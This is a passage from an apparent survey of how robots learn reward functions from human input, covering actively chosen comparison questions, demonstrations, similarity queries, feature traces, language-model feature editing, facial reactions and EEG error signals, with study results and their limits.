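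In four simulated tasks, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. The researchers then tested both methods with 15 people on two of the simulations and with 12 people on a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulations. However, the method relies on the choice model to predict which questions a person will find hard, so errors in the model make it worse at picking easy ones.

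Another way to handle hard questions is to offer an "about equal" answer. The choice model then needs a threshold δ, the smallest difference in return that people notice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ at 1, the chance of an "about equal" answer is 46% when the returns are the same and 10% when they differ by 3. Allowing this answer reduced mistakes by simulated users and stopped identical clips from getting the top volume-removal score, but choosing comparisons by information gain still led to faster learning than volume removal.

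Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. Each question has a threshold, such as 0.1 bits of information, that reflects the time or effort it takes to answer. The robot stops when every available question is expected to yield less than its threshold. Continuing in the hope of a better question later doesn't help, because the same question yields less on average as the robot learns more. The designer still has to decide how to convert a person's time or effort into bits.

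### Starting from a demonstration

A robot that starts with no information about the reward can need many questions just to find roughly the right weights. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) start with a demonstration. They treat it as a noisy choice among all possible trajectories, which gives the robot an initial belief about the weights, and then refine that belief with comparisons.

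In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave a reward as accurate as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. But for the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, because together they made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

In tests, the robot learned as much per question from ranking three trajectories from best to worst as from picking the best of five, because a ranking also includes information about the trajectories that didn't come first.

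Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They preferred the robot trained with comparisons but didn't rate it as easier to train. Several complained about the wait, because the software took about 45 seconds to generate each question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops the approach further and includes a way for the robot to decide when to use each kind of input.

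### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might steer carefully around the laptop but ignore how close the mug gets to a person at the table. The robot's initial belief then includes a misleading weight for distance from the person, and it wastes its first questions correcting that weight.

Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the robot asks anything. They approximate it with a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution), sort the features into three groups and reset the distribution for each group:

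| Group | Coffee example | Centre of the new belief | Spread of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance from the laptop | As in the demonstrations | As in the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | Distance from the person | Zero | Flat, with no weight favoured |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Zero | Narrow |

An earlier method by the same researchers finds the poorly taught features from how features vary in the demonstrations. To find the irrelevant features, the software asks a language model, GPT-5.2, ten times whether each feature matters for the task. It uses the majority answer, and a larger majority makes the belief narrower. The robot then selects questions by ordinary information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so the robot tends to select pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

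The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to judge only by those. (In the off-road experiment by Nayak and colleagues, people gave the explanations instead.) The robot then learns from the answer, assuming the other features had no influence on it.

Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that carried either coffee or a sharp utensil. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones in its ten demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Resetting the belief improved on standard active selection by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had neglected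 both the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

Most of this gain seems to come from discarding the misleading evidence. Narrowing only the irrelevant weights helped less, as did focusing questions on the poorly taught features without resetting the belief. But if the software mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discards good evidence, and the robot does worse until enough answers replace that evidence.

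#### What 12 people found

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task with and without the reset belief, and with and without explanations. In each condition they answered ten questions about a robot that had learned poorly about the laptop and ten about one that had learned poorly about the person. The reset and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. But the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features. The study therefore supports how the robot used the sorting but doesn't show that it could sort features from real people's demonstrations.

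Explanations made the questions easier to understand and answer. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the average was about 17 with explanations and about 25 without them. Resetting the belief had no effect on workload. But people didn't clearly prefer the explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature. One participant liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

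The researchers also compared these workload scores with those of 12 different people, who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions with explanations and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding the arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. So comparisons take less physical effort, but the study provides no good evidence that they are less mentally demanding.

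#### Why explanations can hurt later

In the simulations, explanations helped at first, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others.

The limit on the size of the weights makes this worse. Their squares can add up to at most 1, so that the robot can't keep inflating them. Suppose the correct weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for distance from the person. If a run of answers about the person pushes that weight up to 0.9, the laptop's weight can be at most 0.44. The robot then gives the person about twice as much weight as the laptop, although its owner cares more about the laptop. More answers about the person alone won't correct this.

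Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, so that people eventually weigh all the features together again. They haven't tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

### Designing new scenes for the questions

Even the best pair of trajectories can't show much if the scene is uninformative. For example, no comparison on a table without a laptop will show how much the owner cares about laptops. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore designs the scene along with the comparison. People see the trajectories as arrows drawn over a simulated scene, so nobody has to rearrange real furniture.

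The software samples a varied set of possible weights from the belief. It plans the best trajectory under each sample, then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. This produces clear contrasts, such as a short route over a camera and a longer one around it. An outer search repeats the process in different scenes, using the results so far to predict which changes, such as moving the laptop or turning a grass path into gravel, would make the question more informative.

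The researchers tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per method on each of two tasks: carrying coffee over a cluttered table without passing over electronics, and delivering food while avoiding asphalt roads. The researchers told participants what to prefer, which let them measure how closely the learned reward correlated with the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows medians. Higher is better for ease, and lower is better for workload.

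| How the software made the questions | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing (1–7) | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random movements in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

The gap between 0.97 and 0.75 wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because a few people didn't follow the instructions. The other differences in correlation between CRED and the two alternatives were significant. CRED needs much more computation because it has to plan a new set of trajectories for every scene it considers.

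### Selecting questions for a neural reward

All these methods sample possible rewards from a belief, which is practical with eight weights but very hard with a neural network. Even a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has over 4,000 weights, and a table of how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other has more than 16 million entries. A common shortcut is to train about five separate networks and ask about pairs on which the networks disagree.

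Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief over far fewer numbers. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight answers and records how its parameters change. From this record it extracts the 200 main directions of change. After that, it describes every candidate network by how far to move in each direction:

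θ = θ* + A · z

where θ* is the network after the initial training, the columns of A are the 200 directions and z is the list of 200 distances. The belief is a Gaussian over z, so the software can cheaply draw 100 networks from it and use them to calculate information gain.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief about z. These filters are a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. This one moves its estimate in proportion to the gap between the predicted answer and the actual one, and is most responsive when the prediction was close to 50%. Each update needs only the latest answer, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrained on all the earlier ones.

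Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 scripted answers per task after the initial eight. A run took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time with five separate networks. The slowest alternative took 13 hours. PreferenceEKF also predicted held-out answers at least as well as the other methods. Robot policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about the same across methods, so PreferenceEKF's main practical advantage is speed.

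### When random questions are good enough

The experiments on PreferenceEKF also raise doubts about how much selection adds. PreferenceEKF predicted answers almost as well with random questions as with selected ones, and the small difference could have been chance. Selection did clearly help the method that used five separate networks. PreferenceEKF may have benefited less because it already learned so much from each answer.

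When Zhou and Biyik used answers from human crowdworkers instead of a script, selecting comparisons didn't help any of the five methods they tested. They suspect the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a belief about one person's reward can't represent. The scripted answers also contained mistakes, but they all came from the same underlying reward.

Random pairs can also work well if the available trajectories already vary in the right ways. Merker and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen and had to keep clear of a cat and a stove. When the robot had learned poorly how to point the knife, ten random questions led to much the same behaviour as ten selected ones, because the stored trajectories covered such a wide range of knife angles that almost any pair was informative. But few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove.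 When the robot had learned poorly how far to stay from one of them, the knife passed closer to that one after random questions than after questions chosen with the reset belief. Standard active selection had the same problem, so using a misleading belief to select questions may be no better than choosing them at random.

Varied scenes have a similar effect. In simulations of CRED's delivery task, random movements in random scenes performed about as well as designed questions. These movements didn't have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. CRED did better than random movements in the study with real people. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines whether designed questions beat random ones for language models, whose outputs may already provide a wide range of comparisons.

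Choosing comparisons carefully is most worthwhile when each one takes a lot of time or effort to answer. With a wearable assistive robot, a person may have to walk with a new setting for minutes before they can judge it. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compare each new setting with the previous one, so that every trial yields an answer. Their software can't calculate in advance how a setting will affect the wearer, such as how much effort they will use, so it has to learn this as well. It chooses trials that should reduce uncertainty about both these effects and the person's preferences. In tests with 30 simulated users, it learned those preferences in fewer trials than a method that chose trials by mutual information alone.

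## Teaching the robot which features matter

A neural network that learns a reward from preference queries has to learn both the features and their weights from the same few answers. Some researchers therefore first collect a separate kind of input that teaches only the features, then use comparisons or demonstrations to find the weights. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) make the general case for this in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They argue that people are the final judges of what a robot does, so matching the robot's representation to theirs should be a goal in its own right rather than just a hoped-for by-product of learning the task.

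The methods differ mainly in what they require of people. Some need a person who can name a feature or physically demonstrate it, while others only need someone who can recognise that two behaviours are alike.

### How a few answers can fit the wrong feature

In the simulated arm that Bobu and colleagues used for *SIRL*, 2,037 numbers describe each trajectory. Suppose the owner answers ten preference queries, and any number unrelated to the choice is equally likely to be higher or lower in the chosen trajectory. The chance that such a number is always higher or always lower in the chosen trajectory is 2 in 1,024, so about four of the 2,037 would fit all ten answers by luck. A neural network can also combine numbers, which gives it many more ways to fit the answers for the wrong reason.

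A robot's measurements also tend to change together, because moving one joint moves everything attached to it. More answers of the same kind may not distinguish a relevant measurement from an irrelevant one that always changes with it.

Demonstrations have the same weakness. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm around a laptop and past someone at a table. The guide might want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person at the table, or do both, and a network could even learn to reward curved movements.

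### Asking which two behaviours are alike

Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) uses similarity queries, in which a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Bobu and colleagues chose this relative question because people's answers to whether two trajectories are similar would depend on their own thresholds for "similar".

Suppose two trajectories both stay low and well away from the laptop, but go round opposite sides of the table. A third is almost the same as the first, except that it crosses the laptop. An owner who cares about the table and the laptop will probably judge the first two most similar, although a computer comparing raw positions would choose the first and third. The owner's choice is evidence that crossing the laptop matters and the side of the table doesn't.

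The person doesn't have to name or demonstrate these features. Ideally, their answer also doesn't depend on what they want that day. Someone who usually keeps the mug away from the laptop may want an espresso right beside it, to leave the rest of the table clear, but a trajectory that crosses the laptop is still different from one that doesn't.

A neural network, φ, turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers (six in the simulations). The distance d between two trajectories is the sum of the squared differences between their lists. Training uses a triplet loss:

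L(A, P, N) = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α)

Here A is a reference trajectory called the anchor, P is the one that should be close to it, and N is the odd one out. The loss is zero once N is further from A than P is, by at least the margin α.

A similarity query has no anchor, since the person only says that two trajectories belong together. SIRL therefore calculates the loss twice, with each of the two as the anchor, and adds the results. Suppose the margin is 1, the squared distance between the similar pair is 1, and the squared distances from each of them to the odd one out are 1.5 and 3. The losses are

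max(0, 1 − 1.5 + 1) = 0.5

max(0, 1 − 3 + 1) = 0

The second trajectory is already far enough from the odd one out, but the first is too close to it. SIRL would have missed this if it had used only the second as the anchor. Training moves the similar pair closer together and pushes the first trajectory away from the odd one out. If the squared distance between the similar pair reaches 0.8, for example, and the squared distance between the first trajectory and the odd one out reaches 1.8, the loss with the first trajectory as the anchor is also zero.

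SIRL then freezes φ and trains a second network, R, on its output to learn what a particular person wants. This training uses ordinary preference queries and the Bradley-Terry model, with R(φ(A)) and R(φ(B)) in place of the two returns.

For a new person or a new day, only R has to change. Unlike the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, which scores every step, this one scores a whole trajectory, so it suits a robot that plans several complete paths and picks one. Its published version requires all trajectories to have the same length.

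### Similarity answers in two simulated worlds

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL with simulated people, whose true features they knew. The simpler world, GridRobot, was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each path had nine positions and ended with the robot holding an object at some angle. The four true features were the distances to the laptop and each obstacle, and the size of the angle.

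The second world, JacoRobot, was the simulated seven-joint arm. Its true features were distance from the table, how upright the hand was, horizontal distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with positions in front counting as closer than those to the side. In both worlds, the simulated person answered a similarity query by picking the two trajectories whose true features were closest.

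The researchers varied the number of answers used to train the representation from 100 to 1,000, and compared SIRL with four alternatives:

| Representation | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity answers |
| One person's preferences | The same number of preference answers, from someone who weighs all four features equally |
| Many people's preferences | The same number of preference answers, split among 10 or 50 people with different rewards |
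| Autoencoder | No human answers; the network learns to compress trajectories and reconstruct them |
| Random | Nothing; the network keeps its random starting values |

One test measured how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from each representation. The other trained rewards for 20 new simulated preferences, using 10 to 190 preference queries for each, and measured how often these rewards gave the better of two unseen trajectories the higher score.

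With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both tests in both worlds. In GridRobot, the reward was about as good with 100 answers as with 1,000. The arm was much harder, and rewards built on SIRL beat those built on the random network only with more than 100 answers.

The random network often beat the networks pretrained on preferences. Its weights were random only at the start. The researchers let every representation except SIRL's keep changing during training on the new preferences, since this gave better results. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks had picked up features that merely correlated with the earlier preferences, and that unlearning these was harder than starting from scratch. Spreading the answers over more people didn't reliably help. In GridRobot, when 50 people each gave a fiftieth of the answers, the resulting representation predicted the true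 features worse than the random one did.

The experiment supports using similarity queries for a robot that will serve many people or many preferences. It is weaker evidence for using them with one owner and one task, because SIRL's rewards used up to 1,000 similarity answers in addition to the preference answers. Nobody tested what would happen if the owner spent all that time on preference queries for that task instead.

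### Ten people and two features

Bobu and colleagues then asked ten people to answer queries about the simulated arm. They removed the human figure and reduced the task to two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, which they explained to participants first. Each person answered 100 similarity queries and then 100 preference queries for an assigned situation. In one situation, there was smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. The researchers trained one representation on everyone's similarity answers and compared it with the random network.

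The shared representation was about twice as predictive of the two true features. It also led to rewards that predicted people's preferences better, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

In the held-out-user test, the researchers trained the representation on nine people's similarity answers and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences, repeating this for each person. The results were almost the same as when everyone had contributed, and better than the random network's. This suggests that a home robot could come with a representation trained on other people's answers. But all ten people had heard about the same two features, so the test can't show how well the representation would work for someone who cared about a third feature.

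The researchers raise this doubt themselves, writing that they had almost "engineered" what participants thought about. They would prefer to test people who already use a robot at home and have their own ideas about what matters.

They also had doubts about the questions. The interface showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some people judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle. Others struggled when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another matched in distance from the laptop. To answer, they had to decide which feature mattered more, the kind of decision similarity queries were meant to avoid. Response times varied between queries, so a robot might eventually give less weight to slow answers.

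### Learning features from browsing

Answering a hundred similarity queries is tedious and has no immediate benefit for the person doing it. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) get their triplets from people who are already customising a robot. Their method, CLEA, treats the behaviours that someone tries out as one group and those they scroll past as another. It samples two behaviours from one group and one from the other, and applies the same two-way triplet loss as SIRL.

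Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose sounds, head movements and videos for its screen to show, for example, that it was searching or had found the item. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and play any of them on the robot. On average, each person tried about 73 options, one every 9 seconds, while picking a favourite from a set of three took 27 seconds.

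People only have to know what looks worth trying, but the resulting labels are noisy. Two sounds that someone ignored may have nothing else in common, and people sometimes tried options just to see what the robot could do. CLEA relies on this noise averaging out over many people.

The features transferred to 42 new people, who ranked signals from worst to best. For videos and sounds, CLEA combined with an autoencoder predicted their choices best. For head movements, CLEA only tied with a random network. Dennler and colleagues point out that fearful and excited gestures can involve nearly the same joint positions, so reconstructing the movement accurately, as an autoencoder does, may not help capture its meaning. They also expect CLEA to work less well with people who have already found the behaviours they like and have stopped exploring.

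### Moving the arm to show one feature

If people know which feature the robot is missing, they can teach it directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, called FERL, in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When someone pushes the robot off its path and none of its existing features can explain the push, the robot asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak.

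To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They need to know what the feature is, find a strong example of it, and reduce it steadily, but they don't need to show a good way of doing the task.

A trace provides many comparisons, because every earlier position should have a higher feature value than every later one. FERL fits the feature to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature's value at each position in place of a return.

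A trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in one of the experiments, yields 741 ordered pairs. These comparisons fix only the order within each trace, so FERL also treats the starting points of different traces as ties, and does the same for the end points. This puts all the traces on a common scale, with values near 1 at the start and 0 at the end. If someone can't provide a complete trace, they can rate the ends of a partial one from 0 to 10. Once the robot has learned the new feature, it uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

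Traces contain information that demonstrations lack. The mug is never over the laptop in a good demonstration, so the demonstration can't directly show what makes that position bad. A demonstration also provides evidence about the total reward of a path, whereas a trace ranks the individual positions it passes through.

#### Traces compared with demonstrations

An expert taught a real seven-jointed arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping a cup upright and keeping a suitable distance from a person. The network learned four of them from up to 20 traces each, and the two hardest from up to 40 each. The learned features generally resembled the true ones, even at positions far from any trace. The exception was a feature that penalised colliding with two objects and, more mildly, passing between them. The network learned its overall shape but not the detail.

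Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues then compared FERL with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations. Both had two known features and had to learn a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks, for every number of traces they tested. The network's rewards didn't consistently improve with more data and varied a lot depending on which demonstrations it received.

Twelve people who weren't experts in the method then gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor, which some found frustrating. Their features were slightly less accurate on average than the experts', though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and were far better than untrained ones. Rewards built on them still beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. However, an expert supplied the pushes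 that set the weights. The researchers had also told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify a missing feature on their own.

Some features are also hard to show by moving the robot's arm. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues mention comfort, which is too abstract, and strict limits, which switch on suddenly instead of gradually. FERL worked with 27 numbers for positions, or with numbers for orientation, but the researchers had difficulty training on both together because the network picked up coincidences between them, a problem FERL was designed to prevent.

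The original method adds one missing feature to an existing list. A later version, described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), can also start before a person pushes the robot. The person teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the task so the robot learns how to combine them. This divides the work clearly, but someone must be able to list every feature that matters before the robot begins.

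### Ranking videos to train the robot's vision

SIRL and FERL both worked with exact positions, which a camera doesn't supply. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) teaches features to a network that processes images. In its method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), a person ranks three videos from best to worst without having to say why.

The best video, A, becomes the anchor. RAPL assumes that the second-best, B, should look more like A than the worst, C, does. The network learns to make this probability high:

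P(B is closer to A than C is) = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))]

With distances of 1 and 3, for example, the probability is 88%. RAPL calculates each distance using optimal transport, which matches the frames of two videos so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. It can therefore compare two robots that do the same thing at slightly different times.

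The rankings train only the vision network. The reward comes from matching the robot's camera images to a video of behaviour that the person likes. Each image earns more reward the more it resembles the corresponding frames of that video. Tian and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its last layer, which reduced each image to 32 numbers.

In a test of RAPL, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as with the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time. When the arm used a reward model trained directly on the same 150 rankings, it succeeded no more than about 10% of the time, and doubling the rankings to 300 improved this only a little. Maps of what influenced each network showed that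 the direct reward model relied heavily on the arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal.

RAPL had an advantage in this comparison because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations. But the demonstrations alone can't explain the result, because several other vision networks were tested with the same matching procedure and did about as badly as the direct reward model.

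Unlike SIRL's similarity queries, these rankings depend on what the person wants. If the owner doesn't currently care about the laptop, the rankings don't train RAPL's network to separate videos by distance from the laptop. This is efficient for one preference, but the network may lack a feature that the owner needs later.

#### Twenty real rankings per task

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied RAPL to a real robot arm, using rankings from real people. The robot had already learned three tasks from demonstrations, but it often did them in ways the user disliked. It put its gripper inside a cup of water, squeezed a bag of chips in the middle, and picked up a fork by the tines or dropped it from too high.

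The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned from these and then generated 200 rankings of its own, which the researchers used to adjust the policy directly, without further trial and error. In 15 arrangements of each task, the user judged whether the robot had behaved as they wanted. The table gives the share of arrangements in which it had.

| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
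|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, trained on 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model, trained on 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model, trained on 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With only 15 attempts per score, a gap of 0.1 means very little. RAPL's gains over the original policy are larger than that on all three tasks, and it clearly outperformed a direct reward model trained on the same 20 rankings. With 60 rankings, the direct model roughly matched RAPL on the cup and fork tasks. Needing fewer rankings matters on a physical robot, where collecting 200 human rankings for one task took about a day.

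### Letting a language model propose the features

People can often say what is wrong more easily than they can show it. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the missing feature and hints at the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to turn such a correction into up to three changes:

1. It adds a feature if the current list doesn't cover the complaint, and writes code to measure it. Here that is distance from the laptop.
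2. It broadens features that are too specific, so that "laptop" becomes "electronic devices". This step resembles an earlier method called GIFT.
3. It removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations of good behaviour, which someone still has to provide. Apart from that, a person only has to name the problem in everyday words.

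FLEX's main competitor was *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which can only add features. In seven scenarios on a grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. The add-only method scored 1 when a feature was missing, but only 0.59 when the robot had to broaden an existing one. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list gave inconsistent scores, from 0.64 to 0.99. On a simulated arm that received five corrections in a row, FLEX kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

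Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding their intent, doing the task well and avoiding unintended effects. However, the researchers assigned the preferences and chose widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The language model fills in the gaps with common sense, which the researchers acknowledge fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. These might include wanting an espresso beside the laptop. FLEX also ignores anything a correction implies about weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change how much weight the laptop gets.

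An experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives some reason to leave the weights to people. A language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It picked the right three features (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them badly. The reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre a second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though neither is a mistake in this task, and it favoured staying in place. This is a single untuned reward, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

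#### When the language model picks the wrong features

Hwang and colleagues reduce the damage from such mistakes by treating the language model's choices as advice. Their robot arm had 19 numbers describing its hand, the objects and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). The reward model learns from demonstrations as usual, with an extra penalty:

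mask penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The software changes one number at a time by a random amount. If the instruction concerns only the table, and changing the laptop's position lowers the reward from 0.6 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. Training discourages the reward from depending on the laptop's position, but the dependence can remain if the demonstrations strongly support it.

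A simpler approach is to set all the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's, because zeroing a relevant number that had been mistakenly marked irrelevant erased its information. A model that received the instruction but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the penalty method.

With clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. That share rose to nearly half with vague instructions, such as "Stay away". To clarify a vague instruction, a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and looked for what the person had detoured to avoid. It found the right meaning about 76% of the time. Clarifying the instructions cut the share of wrongly included numbers to about 30%, although slightly more of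 the relevant ones were missed.

People can also use words to describe behaviour without judging it. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), phrases such as "move faster" describe how one trajectory differs from another. A network learns to represent trajectories and phrases in the same space, so that adding the phrase to the first trajectory's position should give the second's. Like answers to similarity questions, these phrases teach the robot which differences people notice, but they also name those differences.

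Even a correctly named feature may matter only in some situations. Distance from a stove, for instance, is more important when the stove is hot. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) handles this by learning an adjustment for each feature that depends on the robot's surroundings, separately from the weights that balance the features against each other. A person could then teach the robot once that a cold stove is harmless, without reconsidering how much they care about the laptop.

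## Learning from reactions, corrections and brain signals

People also show what they think of a robot's behavior without rating it. They frown when it drops something, push its arm away from a laptop or take over the controls. An electrode cap can also pick up their brain's response to a mistake. Robots can learn from these signals without interrupting people to ask questions. But people don't intend most of these signals as ratings, so the robot has to work out what caused each one.

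### Facial reactions

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning from facial reactions in two stages. In the first stage, people watch a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the viewers' reactions. In the second, people watch a task whose rewards are unknown, and the network's predictions serve as the reward. The network receives no information about the task, so researchers can try it on a different task.

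For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes of the game Robotaxi. A bus drove around a grid and gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, but lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Each person started with $12 in poker chips, and their final payment depended on how the bus did, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research. The bus switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so it often did something annoying.

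Software measured the movements of each person's head and facial muscles. The network estimated the probability of each of the three rewards from a few seconds of these measurements. To work out which reward each object gave, the researchers considered all six ways of matching rewards to objects and updated the probability of each matching after every event.

Suppose the bus hits a parked car, and the observer's face leads the network to give a 50% chance to −5, 30% to −1 and 20% to +6. If all six matches were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a parked car is worth −5 rises from 33% to 50%. After a second crash with the same reaction, it is

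0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.66

A network that is unsure about single reactions can therefore still reach the right answer over a whole episode.

Cui and colleagues measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guesses. On episodes they had held back from training, the network ranked the three objects significantly better than chance. The task is hard even for people. When six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from similar videos, with the objects' identities hidden, their average τ was 0.21, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best of them scored 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and one did worse than chance.

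In a live test, the bus changed its plans in response to the facial reactions of ten new people. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the reward function with the highest estimated probability was one that led to the best behaviour. The test was informal because of the pandemic. The participants were unpaid friends of the researchers, and they watched at home without having practised the game.

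To test the network on a different task, the researchers had shown 14 of the original participants a real robot arm that was supposed to put only drinks cans in a recycling bin. Each person watched seven of eight fixed movements. The network, trained on Robotaxi reactions, scored how positive each person's face was throughout each movement, and the researchers averaged these scores over time and across people. Ranking the eight movements by average score gave an order that correlated with their true rewards (τ = 0.70). This is encouraging evidence that a network trained on reactions to a game can interpret reactions to a robot, at least from the same people. But it took 14 people's reactions to rank eight movements, and the researchers didn't train a robot on the result.

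Individual expressions were often ambiguous. Smiles were common but had little connection with whether the event was good or bad. People may smile because they are pleased, amused or frustrated, yet several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones, typically after about a second and a half. Small and large losses produced similar reactions.

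The researchers also tried to predict whether each action was the best available and how much better or worse it was than the bus's usual behaviour. These models only memorised their training data, perhaps because a person's face barely changes between neighbouring moments, even when the labels are very different. In this experiment, faces were useful for telling good events from bad ones, but not for judging each decision that led to them.

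### Error signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices a mistake, including one made by a robot, the recording shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, so a person doesn't have to decide to give feedback.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these responses to train a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. A small neural network, the decoder, takes two seconds of EEG and estimates the probability p that it contains an error response. The reward is

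r = 1 − p

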